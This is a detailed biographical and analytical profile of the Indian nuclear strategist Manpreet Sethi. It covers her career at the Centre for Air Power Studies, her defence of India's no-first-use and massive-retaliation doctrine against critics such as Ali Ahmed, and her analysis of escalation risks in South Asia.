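# Manpreet Sethi: Indian nuclear strategist at the Centre for Air Power Studies

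## Her career, her institution and her honours

Manpreet Sethi is an Indian scholar of nuclear strategy and a Distinguished Fellow at the Centre for Air Power Studies (CAPS) in New Delhi, a defence research institute with close ties to the Indian Air Force. She has led its work on nuclear questions for about twenty years. Her main subject is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than any gain could justify. She defends India's policy of no first use (NFU), a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to an attack.

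Many colleges and armed forces institutions treat her 2009 book on Indian nuclear strategy as essential reading, according to *Dr Manpreet Sethi*, the staff biography published by CAPS (now the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, or CAPSS). Abroad, she advises the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based network of former officials and experts that works to reduce nuclear risks, and she sits on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock.

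### Education and posts

Sethi received her doctorate in international relations from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi in 1997, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She earned it at the university's Centre for Latin American and West European Studies, though she later specialised in India, China and Pakistan. Her first book, published in 1999, was about Argentina's nuclear policy.

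In 1997 she also joined the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), which CAPSS describes as New Delhi's only national security think tank at the time. She worked there on nuclear proliferation, export controls and disarmament. CAPSS says she stayed until 2002, but *Manpreet Sethi* in South Asian Voices and *Sethi, Manpreet* in the journal *Cadmus* both give 2001. The earlier year is more likely, because the *Cadmus* entry was written much closer to the events, when her 2008–2010 fellowship was still current, and her next project began in 2002. However, the two pages that give 2001 share so much wording that they probably have a common source, and a move around the end of 2001 would explain both dates.

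From 2002 to 2005 she researched nuclear power and India's energy security for the Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the country's nuclear programme. She worked at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in New Delhi, which is not the Washington institute of the same name. CAPSS counts her among the founder members of CAPS, where she helped to build the nuclear studies programme.

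Until Air Commodore Jasjit Singh died in 2013, Sethi worked mostly in institutes that he led or had founded. He headed IDSA from 1987 to 2001 and was the founding director general of both the New Delhi centre and CAPS, according to the Centre for Air Power Studies' *Air Cmde Jasjit Singh AVSM, VrC, VM (Retd)*.

From 2008 to 2010 she was a fellow of the Centre de Sciences Humaines, a French research centre in New Delhi. APLN's *Manpreet Sethi* lists two papers from her time there, one on the strategy of India as a "second tier" nuclear state and the other on what India could learn from French nuclear power. In May 2015 she completed a two-year fellowship from the Indian Council of Social Science Research on a code of conduct for outer space. A book on the same subject appeared that year.

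She remained at the Centre for Air Power Studies throughout. She was a Senior Fellow when *Cadmus* printed its entry on her, and a Distinguished Fellow by January 2022, when the programme for the centre's webinar *Nuclear Strategy* (2022) listed her under that title. In 2012 she was a member of the Prime Minister's Informal Group on Disarmament. She has also taken part in Track II talks, which bring together experts and former officials of different states unofficially. The British think tank BASIC, in *Dr Manpreet Sethi*, lists her as a non-resident fellow as of 2026 and credits her with nine books, four monographs and 150 papers.

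### The Centre for Air Power Studies

Jasjit Singh, a decorated fighter pilot who had served as Director of Operations at Air Headquarters before he turned to research, founded CAPS in 2001. The obituary *Jasjit Singh* (2013), on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called him "a rite of passage for US strategic analysts" who came to the subcontinent. On 25 July 2025 the institute changed its name to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies to reflect a wider range of work.

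CAPS is legally independent. A non-profit trust, the Forum for National Security Studies, governs it, and a former foreign secretary chairs the trustees. But the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies also lists the Vice Chief of the Air Staff and the defence ministry's Secretary (Defence Finance) as ex officio trustees, and the Chief of the Air Staff as an ex officio adviser. Every director general so far has been a retired air force officer. In June 2023 the institute held a seminar on nuclear strategy with the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, at the Air Force Auditorium in New Delhi. The serving Vice Chief opened the seminar (Centre for Air Power Studies, 2024).

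Sethi's closest contact with officials is through teaching. Twice a year she runs the Nuclear Strategy Capsule, a short course for senior officers of the armed forces and for officials from the foreign ministry, the Department of Atomic Energy, the National Security Council Secretariat and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state body that develops India's weapons. According to CAPSS, the course has run for 14 years and more than 1,600 officers have attended, an average of nearly 60 per session. Attendance is a measure of her access, but it doesn't show how far the course has changed anyone's thinking. She also lectures regularly at the National Defence College, which trains senior officers.

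According to a biography on the scholar Joseph Camilleri's website, Sethi has also done research projects for DRDO and for Strategic Forces Command, the military command that manages India's nuclear forces. The projects covered ballistic missile defence and tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range, often low-yield weapons for battlefield use.

Sethi can put her arguments directly to people who would have to carry out a nuclear strategy, and hear their objections. An outside academic would struggle to get this access. At the webinar in January 2022, she shared the programme with two former heads of Strategic Forces Command and a former head of DRDO.

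Her audience, some of her clients and the bodies that have honoured her overlap heavily, and all belong to the state whose doctrine she assesses. A reader has reason to wonder how freely she could criticise that doctrine. Her columns for CAPS carry a disclaimer that the views are her own and not necessarily the institute's, but this does little to resolve the doubt.

Her writing is better evidence of her independence. In one of those columns, *The Logic of No First Use Strategy*, Sethi (2023) rejected a complaint, which she attributed to India's "military and strategic community", that NFU is to blame for India's failure to deter cross-border terrorism from Pakistan and Chinese encroachment at the border. She also recommended negotiated limits on the deployment of missile defences, a technology on which she had done contract work. An author who was not free to disagree would hardly have volunteered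 either opinion. However, she agrees with the government on the doctrine itself. In *The Making of India's Nuclear Doctrine*, Sethi (2023) maintained that its principles rest on "largely immutable basics" of deterrence and that successive reviews had found no need to revise it. She may well have reached that view on the merits, but it is also the most comfortable one for someone in her position, so its credibility depends on her arguments and gains little from her standing as an independent expert.

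### Honours

In 2014 Sethi received the K. Subrahmanyam Award from IDSA, her first employer. K. Subrahmanyam was the strategist who convened the board that drafted India's nuclear doctrine. According to IDSA's *K.Subrahmanyam Award*, the prize goes to an Indian scholar, journalist or analyst for an outstanding contribution to strategic and security studies. A jury appointed by IDSA chooses the winner and prefers candidates under fifty. IDSA's 2015 call for nominations offered a modest 50,000 rupees, and the sum has since doubled. APLN calls the award a national honour, which slightly overstates the standing of a research institute's prize. The award does have official weight, since the defence minister of the day, who was also IDSA's president, presented the 2012 award in person (IDSA 2012).

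Her other three honours are military commendations. The Chief of the Air Staff, head of the Indian Air Force, commended her on 8 October 2020, Air Force Day, and the Commander-in-Chief of Strategic Forces Command commended her on 15 August 2022. BASIC also lists a 2026 commendation from the Chief of Defence Staff, the country's top military officer, but gives no month. General Anil Chauhan retired from that post on 30 May, according to News On AIR's *CDS General Anil Chauhan retires after over four decades of military service* (2026), so the commendation could have come from him or his successor.

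CAPSS describes the first two commendations as rare for a civilian. That is plausible, though Chauhan gave his commendation medal to another civilian, the defence journalist Manjeet Negi, in May 2026 (Indian Broadcasting World, *India Today's Manjeet Negi receives CDS Commendation Medal for defence journalism*, 2026).

The only evidence for Sethi's four honours is biographical notes, mostly from organisations she belongs to. Several of these notes agree on the first three, and an institute with the Vice Chief of the Air Staff among its trustees is unlikely to have invented a commendation from the Chief. BASIC is the only source for the 2026 commendation.

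### India's nuclear doctrine

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and met with sanctions and wide criticism. In Sethi's account, the government published a doctrine partly to answer that pressure by explaining why it had tested and what limits it would accept. Subrahmanyam and General Krishnaswamy Sundarji had recommended a policy of no first use in the early 1980s, and India proposed it to Pakistan in 1994. After the tests, a new National Security Advisory Board of retired officials and academics, with Subrahmanyam as convenor, wrote a draft doctrine. The national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, released it on 17 August 1999, three weeks after the end of the Kargil conflict, in which Indian forces fought to evict Pakistani soldiers from heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. The US State Department said it did not find the draft "an encouraging document". The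 board's text, which has remained a draft, described a policy of "retaliation only" and a force of aircraft, mobile land-based missiles and weapons at sea. The Arms Control Association reproduced it in *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*.

India's official nuclear doctrine is a press note of 4 January 2003 from the Prime Minister's Office (2003). It commits India to credible minimum deterrence, which means keeping only the nuclear forces needed to make retaliation believable. India promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, and not to use them against states that have none. As an exception to both promises, India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. The 1999 draft had no such clause. In that draft India also threatened "punitive" retaliation,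 but in the 2003 note it threatens massive retaliation "designed to inflict unacceptable damage". Because the doctrine covers Indian forces anywhere, a single small Pakistani nuclear weapon fired at Indian troops on Pakistani soil would count as a first strike, and India's declared response would be massive retaliation. Only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can order it.

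A pledge to strike second deters nobody unless the country making it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The 1999 draft therefore dwelt on survival, through mobile and dispersed forces, deception, duplicate systems and a chain of command that would outlast a surprise attack. The 2003 note likewise recorded approval of alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes "in all eventualities". George Fernandes, then India's defence minister, was asked to respond to press reports that the advisory board now wanted the government to review the pledge. He replied that India would keep it because the country had an adequate ability to strike back, as Dawn reported in *New Delhi to stay with N-doctrine*. The doctrine has not changed since, and *India Amidst the Nuclear Nations* (Prasad, November 2026) still treats it as India's declared position.

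## What her books argue about credible deterrence

Sethi's main work, *Nuclear Strategy: India's March Towards Credible Deterrence* (2009), spends nearly 400 pages on what India must build, decide and announce before an adversary will believe its threat to retaliate. She drew on conversations with K. Subrahmanyam and Jasjit Singh, who both helped write the draft doctrine, so the book is close to an insider's account of official thinking. *India's nuclear deterrence strategy* (2010), a review in The Hindu, praised the book's lucidity. Ali Ahmed, a research fellow at IDSA who wanted the doctrine changed, recommended it as a primer and placed it in the middle of Indian opinion, between hyper-nationalists and radical critics.

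### From political weapon to assured retaliation

Sethi sees nuclear weapons as political instruments. In her view, a state holds them to stop others from using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them, and can't win a war with them. Her reasoning depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, the one that strikes first must consider the damage it will suffer as well as the damage it will do. In *Using Nuclear Weapons First*, Sethi (2013) applied this reasoning even to a country about to lose a conventional war. She argued that the country could recover from that defeat, but that using nuclear weapons would bring it severe damage or annihilation.

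India does not need to match its rivals' number of warheads, because a state that deters by punishment needs only enough surviving warheads to do unacceptable damage. A state must compare forces if it plans to fight a nuclear war, since it has to destroy enemy weapons and limit the damage to itself. Sethi (2009) concluded in a companion study, *Nuclear deterrence in second tier nuclear weapon states*, that small arsenals deter on the same basis as large ones. How much damage is unacceptable depends on the adversary. Sethi (2014) warned in *Counter-Strike* against assuming that others would tolerate only as much damage as India would. She suggested that richer countries will accept less loss and countries with closed political systems will accept more.

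Sethi compares deterrence to a three-legged stool whose legs are capability, the resolve to use it, and the communication of both to the adversary. In *Counter-Strike* she judged India's resolve and communication to be weak. A former Pakistani minister had told her at a conference that Pakistan's military leaders thought India would never have the will to start even a conventional war, for fear of escalation. Sethi concluded that Pakistan doubted India's will rather than its weapons. One conversation is thin evidence, but her remedies were easy to carry out. She wanted the government to announce meetings of the Political Council, publicise war games in which an adversary uses nuclear weapons, and publish a periodic defence review, as other nuclear powers do.

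Surprise helps an army in a conventional war, but a nuclear deterrent works only if the adversary knows it exists. A government that discloses too much about its forces, however, makes them easier to attack. Sethi's compromise is to publicise the force's existence, its chain of command and the certainty of retaliation, while keeping the specifics of the arsenal secret.

If retaliation is assured, she argues, a country gives up little by promising not to fire first. Her 2009 book has a table, which she reprinted in 2013, that rates the danger for each pairing of policies:

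| Policies of the two countries | Risk of nuclear war | Threshold for using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Both allow first use | Very high | Low |
| Only one allows first use | Relatively low | Relatively high |
| Both pledge no first use | Very low or nil | High |

These ratings are judgements, and two of them are hard to reconcile with her other statements. Sethi rates the chance of war between two first-use states as very high, but she later pointed out that seven nuclear states have first-use strategies and none has used a weapon under them. The table also implies that India and China are nearly safe from each other, but The Hindu's reviewer quoted her as writing that China's pledge "can provide little assurance to India". Both can be true only if secure retaliation provides most of the safety and the pledges add little, which is a weaker claim than the one in the table.

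### How the chapters fit together

The book's eleven chapters begin with the strategies of the major powers, of Pakistan and of China, and then turn to India's. Most of the rest deal with what assured retaliation requires. Someone with the authority to order it must survive an attack, enough weapons must also survive, and India must have the material to make those weapons.

Sethi proposed adding the chiefs of the army, navy and air force to the civilian Political Council. In his review, Ahmed objected that they would bring their services' interests into a political decision, and that the council would consult them anyway. He would have given them, or preferably a single chief of defence staff, an advisory seat at most. His objection is persuasive, because a council that can call for military advice gains little from giving the advisers a vote. Ahmed also found it odd that she left out the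 national security adviser. He suspected that she wanted the officers there to strengthen the politicians' resolve, which would at least fit her worries about India's will.

Sethi largely follows the draft doctrine on survivability, and she considers submarines safer than aircraft or land-based missiles. *INS Arihant and Credible Nuclear Deterrence* (Sethi, 2009) discusses the role of submarines in a strategy of retaliation and the domestic and regional difficulties they would bring. In 2014 she judged the submarine missiles India had tested, with ranges of about 700 and 2,000 kilometres, inadequate against China. She wanted a range of at least 5,000 kilometres so that a submarine could threaten important targets from a safe distance.

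Sethi gives missile defence a narrow role, protecting the retaliatory forces and their command. She regards a shield over Indian cities as virtually impossible without very advanced and expensive technology. Pakistan had already begun to invest in cruise missiles and other countermeasures, and she thought a clear statement of limited aims could slow that competition. The Hindu's reviewer called the chapter a useful introduction but noted that she reported, without testing it, DRDO's claim that its Akash missile was superior to the American Patriot. The reviewer also wanted a harder look at China's record on proliferation and its secretive weapons cooperation with Pakistan, and the lack of one is a significant gap in a book about deterring both countries.

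The chapters on fissile material and civilian nuclear power cover the supply side of a small arsenal. A separate dispute over warhead quality has since arisen. In 2009 a group of DRDO scientists questioned whether India's 1998 thermonuclear test had achieved its announced yield. Sethi considered the dispute irrelevant, because ordinary fission weapons would do unacceptable damage in densely populated countries. In *Examining a Complex Nuclear Dynamic*, Sethi (2023) gave the same answer to the American strategist Ashley Tellis, who saw the lack of reliable high-yield weapons as India's biggest nuclear deficiency. Her answer holds for destructive power but does less to settle Tellis's doubt about whether the designs would work reliably in real conditions.

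Ahmed also criticized her chapter on conventional war. Sethi thinks India could fight a limited war even though both sides have nuclear weapons, and she expected that Indian forces could push deeper in the desert than in more developed areas. Ahmed replied that Pakistan would be more likely to use a nuclear weapon in the desert, where it would cause less collateral damage. He disputed her view that Pakistan's nuclear threshold is low, noting that the word "large" appears three times in the four thresholds named by Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff. Those thresholds concern territory, military losses, the economy and political stability.

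If Ahmed is right about the thresholds, India has more room for a limited war than Sethi's reading implies. Her position is consistent only if Pakistan's stated thresholds are partly bluff, and she later argued much the same. In *Massive Retaliation*, Sethi (2018) pointed out that Pakistan would be unlikely to spend so much on conventional forces if it meant to use nuclear weapons in response to the first limited Indian attack.

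The last chapter, on disarmament, follows from the rest, since a state that values nuclear weapons only for deterring other nuclear weapons would have no use for them if everyone else gave theirs up.

### One small warhead on Pakistani soil

The hardest case for the doctrine is a Pakistani strike with a single small nuclear weapon on Indian troops who have crossed Pakistan's border. Pakistan has a missile for this, the Nasr, with a range of 60 kilometres. It may doubt that an Indian prime minister would carry out the threat of massive retaliation and kill huge numbers of civilians over the loss of some tanks, especially when Pakistan's remaining weapons could then hit Indian cities.

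Sethi has not always favored the word "massive". In 2014 she wrote that it had failed to make the threat of retaliation more credible and that "punitive", the word used in the draft doctrine, had been a wise choice. But she thought it would be politically difficult to return to the old wording, and recommended showing more resolve instead.

By 2018 Sethi was defending India's threat of massive retaliation. Her critics often cite the United States, which announced the same policy in 1954 and gave it up under President Kennedy for flexible response, a range of graded conventional and nuclear options. Sethi answers that the American threat covered any communist aggression anywhere, even conventional attacks, whereas India would be responding to a nuclear attack on its own people. She adds that American planners wanted nuclear weapons they could fight with, while India wants to prevent any nuclear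 use. She also thinks India needs some brinkmanship of its own to counter Pakistan's. Pakistan claims it would go straight to nuclear weapons if attacked conventionally, and she argues that India should make clear that any nuclear use would lead directly to unacceptable damage to Pakistan.

She also redefines "massive" by the damage done. A few warheads on well-chosen targets could wreck a society, so India could keep its promise of massive retaliation without using its whole arsenal. Ahmed, however, argued in *The Illogic of ‘Massive’ Punitive Retaliation* (2012) that India would need more than 300 warheads once it allowed for reserves and for deterring China. Sethi was asking what would devastate Pakistan, whereas Ahmed also counted the weapons needed to stop Pakistan from hitting back.

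Sethi rejects the idea of Indian tactical nuclear weapons. In *The Fatal Attraction of 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons* (2023), she observed that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki would count as tactical by today's yields. An army would need large numbers of such weapons and would have to delegate control over them, and it would still need a strategic arsenal in reserve. Many targets in the region are close to cities. She also doubts that anyone can define a proportionate nuclear reply, which might mean matching the number of weapons, their yield, the kind of target or the number of deaths. Above all, the side that starts a small nuclear war can't count on the other side to keep it small.

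Ahmed (2009) made the opposing case in *Reviewing India's Nuclear Doctrine*, published the same year as Sethi's book. Ahmed started from the same single strike on advancing Indian troops and considered two Indian responses. If India hits Pakistani cities, Pakistan hits Indian ones. If India tries to destroy Pakistan's arsenal, some weapons survive and Pakistan uses them for revenge. Either way, Ahmed argued, India destroys Pakistan but suffers unacceptable damage itself, in response to an attack that did comparatively little harm.

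Ahmed proposed "flexible punitive retaliation" in its place. India would answer a demonstration shot with a strike aimed at no target, and a defensive battlefield strike on Pakistani soil with an equivalent strike. It would respond more heavily to a battlefield strike on Indian territory and reserve massive retaliation for attacks such as an attempt to destroy its leadership or cities. It would also offer terms to end the exchange at the lowest possible level, an idea Ahmed took from General Sundarji. Ahmed (2012) later restated the proposal in *Political Decision-Making and Nuclear Retaliation* as denial for small attacks and punishment for large ones.

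This plan's weak point is Ahmed's expectation that Pakistan would have no incentive to continue after an equal exchange. Pakistan's generals might think they were losing the conventional war and use nuclear weapons again. Sethi's doubts about controlling a small nuclear war apply fully here.

If nuclear wars tend to escalate, that is also a problem for Sethi's own policy of massive retaliation, which would take India to the worst stage at once. *Contra Massive Retaliation*, a paper from the New Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, gives Pakistan's likely counterstrike as perhaps the most important reason to doubt the Indian threat. Sethi comes closest to an answer when she says India could aim its massive reply at Pakistan's nuclear forces. But in 2013 she called a disarming strike "well-nigh impossible" against modern arsenals, and Pakistan would use its surviving weapons for the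 counterstrike.

Sethi responds to the worry that Pakistan, expecting massive retaliation anyway, might open with a massive strike. She argues that the taboo against nuclear use makes it hard for a leader to approve even one small weapon, and harder still to approve a large premeditated attack. That is plausible, although the same taboo would weigh on an Indian leader choosing between a limited reply and the destruction of cities.

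She also relies on a passage by Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, who wrote that Pakistani use of tactical weapons would open the door to "a massive Indian first strike". But she rejects an exception he imagines elsewhere in his book, in which India strikes first if it is certain that an enemy launch is imminent. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, drew attention to that second passage.

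Sethi concedes that India might not retaliate massively if deterrence failed. In 2018 she wrote that massive retaliation "may be an atrocious strategy to follow once deterrence breaks down". In 2023 she distinguished the doctrine, which is meant to deter, from the response after deterrence fails, which could range "from non-nuclear to nuclear". Ahmed also expects a government to choose its response at that point. They disagree over what India should announce in advance. Ahmed wants the announced policy to match the likely response, while Sethi wants it to make Pakistan fear the worst.

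Sethi's objection to first use also weakens her own position on massive retaliation. She argues that a threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe because carrying it out would be irrational, and she comes close to admitting the same of massive retaliation against a single small strike. Pakistan's planners can read this in her columns. Her best remaining argument is that they could never be sure India would hold back. Ahmed relies on the same uncertainty, since he thinks the possibility of massive retaliation is enough to deter and his doctrine would keep that possibility open.

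Ahmed therefore has the better account of what India should do after a small strike. It is harder to choose between Ahmed and Sethi on policy before a strike. Sethi fears that a published scale of replies would make the consequences of a small attack look tolerable, and no one has good evidence on whether Pakistan's generals would see it that way.

The position of her 2009 book is less clear. In his review, Ahmed credits her with recognising that a massive reply "may not be necessary". The review also recommends a flexible posture if deterrence fails, but it is unclear whether that recommendation is hers or his. Her 2014 article suggests it is his, because in it she regretted the word "massive" but rejected flexible response on the grounds that it rests on fighting a nuclear war.

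A commentator in the Indian Defence Review argued that India's official 2003 note potentially allows flexible response. The note promises massive retaliation to "a first strike", a term that Sethi observed in 2018 strategists usually reserve for a large, coordinated attack. She argued that massive retaliation would be credible against such an attack. Taken literally, though, the term would also mean that the note does not commit India to massive retaliation against a single small warhead.

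### The critics of no first use

Massive retaliation has had fewer defenders in India than no first use. When the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies in New Delhi convened a task force to write an alternative doctrine in 2012, its members kept most of the official principles but replaced "massive" with "punitive", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

No first use has powerful critics. In its 2014 manifesto, the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party promised to revise and update the doctrine, and in 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, publicly asked why he should be bound by the pledge (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). In *'No First Use' is Not Sacrosanct*, Kumar (2019) called for separate postures towards China and Pakistan. Ten years earlier, Ahmed had also wanted change but dismissed a differentiated doctrine as untenable.

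Some critics want India to strike first if it sees an enemy preparing to launch. Sethi replies that preparations are often a bluff. She maintains that nearly all of the more than fifty nuclear threats Jasjit Singh listed were attempts at coercion. An Indian strike would make a possible attack certain. This is a strong argument against acting on ambiguous signs, but it is weaker in Menon's case, where India is certain that a launch is coming. Sethi would answer that leaders in a crisis seldom have such certainty.

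She also argues that a no-first-use pledge makes a nuclear force cheaper and safer to run. A credible first-use posture needs accurate missiles, detailed intelligence on enemy weapons, defences against retaliation and authority delegated to commanders in the field. The pledge lets India keep its forces at lower readiness, which reduces the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. It also helps crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first or fears losing its forces if it waits. This benefit depends on the adversary believing the pledge, which becomes harder each time a minister questions it in public.

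Newer critics want to replace the no-first-use pledge with deliberate ambiguity, because precise conventional missiles, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence may threaten India's ability to retaliate. Sethi answered in 2023 that China's conventional missiles were not yet accurate or powerful enough to overwhelm India's nuclear forces, and that India would improve its protection as China improved its weapons. If India threatened to answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons, it would face all the dilemmas of first use. Her argument is sound as long as India keeps pace, which is an assumption about future spending and technology.

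In *25 Years After It Was Drafted, Why India's Nuclear Doctrine Still Remains Relevant*, published in The Indian Express, Sethi (2024) acknowledged that Pakistan now advertises nuclear options at every level of war and that China appears to be expanding its arsenal at an unprecedented rate. In her view, neither development calls for panic, because the draft doctrine let the size of India's force vary with its surroundings. This flexibility makes the doctrine durable, but it also makes "minimum" hard to test, since a government could describe almost any increase as the new minimum.

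Commentators still disagree about how India should respond to Pakistan. One in The Sunday Guardian called for a response that is less than massive but still punitive, while another in Business Standard sided with Sethi and called limited nuclear war a contradiction in terms.

### Her other books

*Argentina's Nuclear Policy* (1999) came out of Sethi's early work on Latin America. With *Nuclear Deterrence and Diplomacy* (2004), she turned to the subject she has worked on since. *Towards a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2009), published in the same year as her main work, is about disarmament. *Nuclear Power: In the Wake of Fukushima* (2012) covers atomic energy after the accident in Japan. She and Shalini Chawla edited *India's Sentinel* (2014), a selection of Jasjit Singh's writings, and *Counter-Strike* is an abridged version of one of its chapters. *Code of Conduct for Outer Space* (2015)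 is about rules for behaviour in orbit. She also edited *The Global Nuclear Landscape* (2022), a volume on energy, non-proliferation and disarmament, which India Quarterly reviewed in 2023.

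## How she explains the risk of nuclear escalation, including from AI

Sethi's case for no first use depends on India having forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. She accepts that two governments with such forces could still stumble into a nuclear war during a crisis, even if both want to avoid one.

### Deterrence stability and crisis stability

Sethi says that one benefit of no first use is crisis stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines this as the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Sethi uses "deterrence stability" to mean that both sides have a second-strike capability, so neither would deliberately start a war. A government that does not want a nuclear war may still fire first if it believes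 it is about to lose its own forces.

In *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, an article for Arms Control Today, Sethi (2024) applied the distinction to Southern Asia, her name for the region of China, India and Pakistan. She judged that deterrence stability had improved because all three countries now have secure second-strike forces. None can disarm another, and none has defences that could protect it from retaliation.

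She thought accidental or inadvertent escalation had become more likely. Pakistan had deployed tactical nuclear weapons, China was mixing conventional and nuclear missiles at the same bases, and India had become more willing to take military action. The three governments had no nuclear dialogue, partly because China refuses to recognise India as a nuclear-armed state. With better surveillance and more precise weapons, leaders were also tempted to use force because they believed they could control what followed.

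Her two categories, deterrence stability and crisis stability, overlap more than she suggests. She supports her claim about deterrence stability with a definition from the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who called a situation stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. If both sides are sure of that, neither has much reason to hurry in a crisis, so Schelling's test also covers a good part of crisis stability. But deterrence stability only requires a potential attacker to doubt that a first strike would work, while crisis stability also requires the potential victim to feel safe enough to wait.

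### Kargil, Balakot and May 2025

Sethi thinks India has gradually learned, through its conflicts with Pakistan since 1998, how to fight under the threat of nuclear war. In her view, nuclear weapons helped to cause the Kargil conflict of 1999, because Pakistan's generals thought India would not dare to respond. They also led the Indian government to limit the fighting by forbidding its aircraft to cross the Line of Control.

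In 2019, after a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, India sent aircraft to strike a militant camp at Balakot, the first time its fighters had entered Pakistani territory since the 1971 war. Pakistan responded by bombing open ground and said it had considered hitting a military complex but decided against it. Sethi sees restraint on both sides, but she also noticed a change in India's behaviour. The Indian navy publicly announced the deployment of major vessels, and India made clear that it would not take sole responsibility for calming the crisis.

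She explains this change with Schelling's analogy of two cars approaching an intersection. Pakistan is the driver who accelerates and expects India to brake, and India now signals that it might not. The analogy shows how Pakistan's nuclear threats could work even if its generals never meant to carry them out. It also shows that India's response has a drawback, because a collision is more likely when neither driver slows down.

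She wrote about the 2025 conflict in a chapter of Golani's *Rewriting the India Pakistan Rulebook* (2025), a CAPSS monograph on Operation Sindoor, India's campaign. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. On the night of 6–7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, four of them in Pakistan proper. Pakistan responded with drones and artillery, and India then attacked airfields, radars and air defences until a ceasefire on 10 May.

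Sethi lists six conditions that made the operation possible. India understood that Pakistan's real nuclear threshold was higher than the one it advertised. It had suitable weapons and joint planning, and the intelligence to aim precisely. India was politically united, and wars elsewhere had made other governments more tolerant of force. The sixth condition was India's policy of no first use. She argues that if India's policy had allowed first use, Pakistan would have feared a nuclear strike on its arsenal and been more likely to use nuclear weapons itself.

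But India's pledge covers only nuclear weapons, and a conventional missile can also destroy a command post. Sethi writes that India's strikes close to nuclear command or storage sites were "deliberate, while carrying a powerful signal". One target was the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. A Pakistani officer who trusted India's pledge could have assumed the missile was conventional, but would still have wondered whether the command centre was the target.

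Sethi's approval of the signal also fits badly with her own advice. Six months before the conflict, she had proposed that nuclear states promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, because such an attack could frighten a government into firing first. The crisis did end without nuclear use, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) credits both sides with steps to avoid escalation. It also describes the Pakistani air and missile bases that India attacked as likely to have nuclear-related roles.

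She accepts the Indian government's account that the two armed forces arranged the ceasefire directly, at Pakistan's request. But she is franker than the government about outside help, and writes that American involvement has been critical to ending crises since 1998. She wants India and Pakistan to rebuild private channels through people such as former diplomats and journalists. She also expects Pakistan to signal more dangerously next time, perhaps by visibly deploying tactical nuclear weapons, which would mean that India's success in 2025 has made the next crisis harder to control.

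Pakistan gives a different account of these events. It described its 2019 air strikes as self-defence and said it had deliberately kept them mild. In 2025 it offered to help investigate the Pahalgam attack, while its defence minister accused India of staging it. The government then celebrated its own campaign as a victory and thanked President Trump for mediating. In *Managed Stability to Competitive Deterrence*, the Pakistani scholar Aqeel Akhtar blames India for upsetting the balance by building destabilising weapons and changing its doctrine to allow for war below the nuclear threshold.

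Sethi agrees that this room exists and that India has learned to use it, but she disagrees about the cause. In her view, Pakistan's nuclear threats protect the militants it sponsors, and India's strikes are a response to terrorism. On the Pakistani reading, the threats protect a weaker country from a stronger neighbour that is looking for ways to fight it. Sethi therefore wants foreign governments to press Pakistan over terrorism, whereas a Pakistani planner would want limits on Indian conventional power.

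### How a nuclear war might start

*Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia* (Sethi, 2024) is a CAPS monograph that Sethi edited as co-chair of a Harvard-linked working group. It brought together two Indian authors, two Pakistanis and an American. Sethi and her co-chair gave them nine possible routes to nuclear use, including an attempt to stop a conventional defeat, a false alarm, a misreading of the other side's intention to launch, and a terrorist attack during a crisis.

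The authors agreed that an intense crisis was more dangerous than a surprise attack in peacetime, and most thought nuclear use unlikely overall. They saw more danger between India and Pakistan than between India and China, whose border clashes happen in thinly populated mountains and whose doctrines are similar. The comparison lacks a Chinese view because the editors could not find a Chinese contributor, despite several attempts.

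Sethi added three routes of her own. A government might fire because it feared losing the ability to retaliate, a pressure known as "use them or lose them". It might believe it could fight and win a limited nuclear war. Or its armed forces might have rehearsed nuclear use so often in exercises that it seemed a normal option.

One of the contributors, Tanvi Kulkarni, wrote specific scenarios. In one she rates as highly plausible, an Indian air strike hits a mobile missile launcher in Pakistan that happens to carry a nuclear warhead. The warhead explodes, and Pakistan mistakes this for a nuclear attack and retaliates, even though India has kept its no-first-use pledge. Kulkarni calls her ratings speculative, but the scenario shows why Sethi cares about mixed conventional and nuclear forces.

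The authors also rated false alarms and unauthorised launches as unlikely, and Sethi suggested that this was because the three countries have traditionally kept their weapons off high alert. That may be changing. SIPRI (2026) estimates that India has 190 warheads and has deployed 12 of them, up from none a year earlier. ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports that they are on a ballistic missile submarine that conducts patrols. In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026), Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, called the deployment "a dangerous escalatory step". A submarine at sea is the hardest part of India's force to destroy, so the patrols strengthen deterrence stability in Sethi's sense, but they reduce the safety margin that comes from storing warheads apart from missiles.

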